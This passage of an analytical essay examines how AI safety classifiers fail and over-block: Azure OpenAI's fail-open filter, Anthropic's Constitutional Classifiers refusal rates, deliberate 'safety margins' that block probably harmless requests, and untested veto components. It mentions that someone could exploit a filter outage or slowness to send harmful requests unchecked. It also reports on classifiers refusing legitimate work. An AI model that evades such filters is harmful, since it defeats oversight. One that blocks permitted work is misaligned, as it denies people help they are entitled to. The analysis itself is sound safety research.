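Azure OpenAI's content filter is fail-open. If it is down or takes too long, the request goes through without filtering. The response has the usual success code, and a separate field contains a message that the content was not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check that field. A developer who discards every reply with this message makes the application fail-closed, so an outage of the same filter can block replies in one product and let them through in another.

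In the earlier example, a system produces a million outputs a day, 1,000 of them harmful. A filter that misses 10% of harmful outputs lets 100 through. If the filter is also unavailable 0.1% of the time, failing open lets through about one more. Failing closed would prevent that one but also block about 1,000 outputs, nearly all of them acceptable.

For ordinary chat, this favors failing open. The calculation assumes that harmful requests are no more common when the filter is down, but someone who noticed the outage, or found a way to slow the filter, could send them unchecked. For rare but catastrophic harms, failing closed is easier to justify.

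Anthropic's documentation covers an overloaded fallback model but not an unavailable classifier. It therefore does not settle whether Claude's classifiers fail open or closed.

### Published refusal rates

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

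Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a newer system in a "shadow deployment", which runs classifiers on real traffic without letting them affect the replies. A probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity, checks every exchange. If its score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

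0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Fewer than one in 100 exchanges that reached the second stage would therefore have ended in a refusal.

Neither part has a veto by itself, as in the cascade described earlier, but the two together do. Because this system adds the two weighted scores, one part can also override the other. Suppose positive scores indicate harm and the system refuses when the total is above zero. With a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −2, the total is 0.75 and the system refuses, although the classifier's score alone would have let the exchange through. With scores of 2 and −3, the total is −0.25 and the exchange goes through, although the probe's score alone would have led to a refusal.

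Cunningham and colleagues present the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as a large improvement, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production queries, so by that comparison the new system refuses about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%, although the final system uses much less compute. The units may also differ, since the 2025 figure is a share of conversations and the later ones are shares of queries. If each conversation has ten queries and each query has a 0.05% chance of being refused, about 0.5% of conversations will contain a refusal.

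These figures include harmful requests that the classifiers were right to refuse, so they give only an upper limit on the false-block rate. If the system refuses 0.05% of queries, false blocks cannot exceed 0.05% of queries, far below the 2% used in the earlier examples. But most refusals could still be mistakes. If 0.01% of queries were harmful and the system refused all of them, four out of five refusals would be false blocks.

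An average over all traffic also does not show who is affected. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all refusals were among them, people working in those fields would see a refusal rate of 5%.

### Classifiers that block harmless requests on purpose

Some false blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. The cybersecurity margin for Fable 5 was larger than in any earlier launch. The post also announced a new classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often than its predecessor.

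Less than six weeks later, Anthropic released the looser biology classifier mentioned earlier. A published refusal rate describes only one version of a classifier, so it can quickly become out of date. The reported 85% cut in biology-related redirections also lacks a baseline, so it could mean a fall from 2% of requests to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. Anthropic expects some false blocks to remain but does not publish their rate.

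Anthropic's billing rules give a partial ranking of its classifiers by how often they block legitimate work. The company charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, but only in categories where it measures few false positives: biology, language-model development and the extraction of internal reasoning. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals at that stage, which suggests that the cybersecurity classifiers block more legitimate work, but the rules don't show how much more.

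### Vetoes that have not failed yet

An outage can prove that a component had a veto on a particular day under one kind of failure, but it reveals little about how many other components could do the same. Suppose a system has 20 unknown veto components, each causing an outage once every ten years on average. About 18 of them would still be unknown after one year, and about 12 after five years. Cloudflare's two outages exposed two different components within three weeks, and the bug behind the second had been there for years.

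A list of public outages will also contain many components that block too much and few monitors that have stopped working. When a fail-closed component breaks, visitors see error pages and the company has to explain them. Users still receive replies when a fail-open filter breaks, so they may never learn that the replies went unchecked.

Documentation fills only part of this gap because it describes how a provider intends the system to behave. Microsoft discloses that Azure's filter fails open, but its overview gives neither the time limit nor the share of requests that go through unfiltered. Anthropic does not publish the full list of which model answers each category of refused request. Customers can measure some of this on their own traffic by counting Azure's unfiltered replies or, as Anthropic recommends, by comparing the number of Claude's refusals with the number of fallback replies.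 These counts cannot reveal an undisclosed dependency that has never failed.
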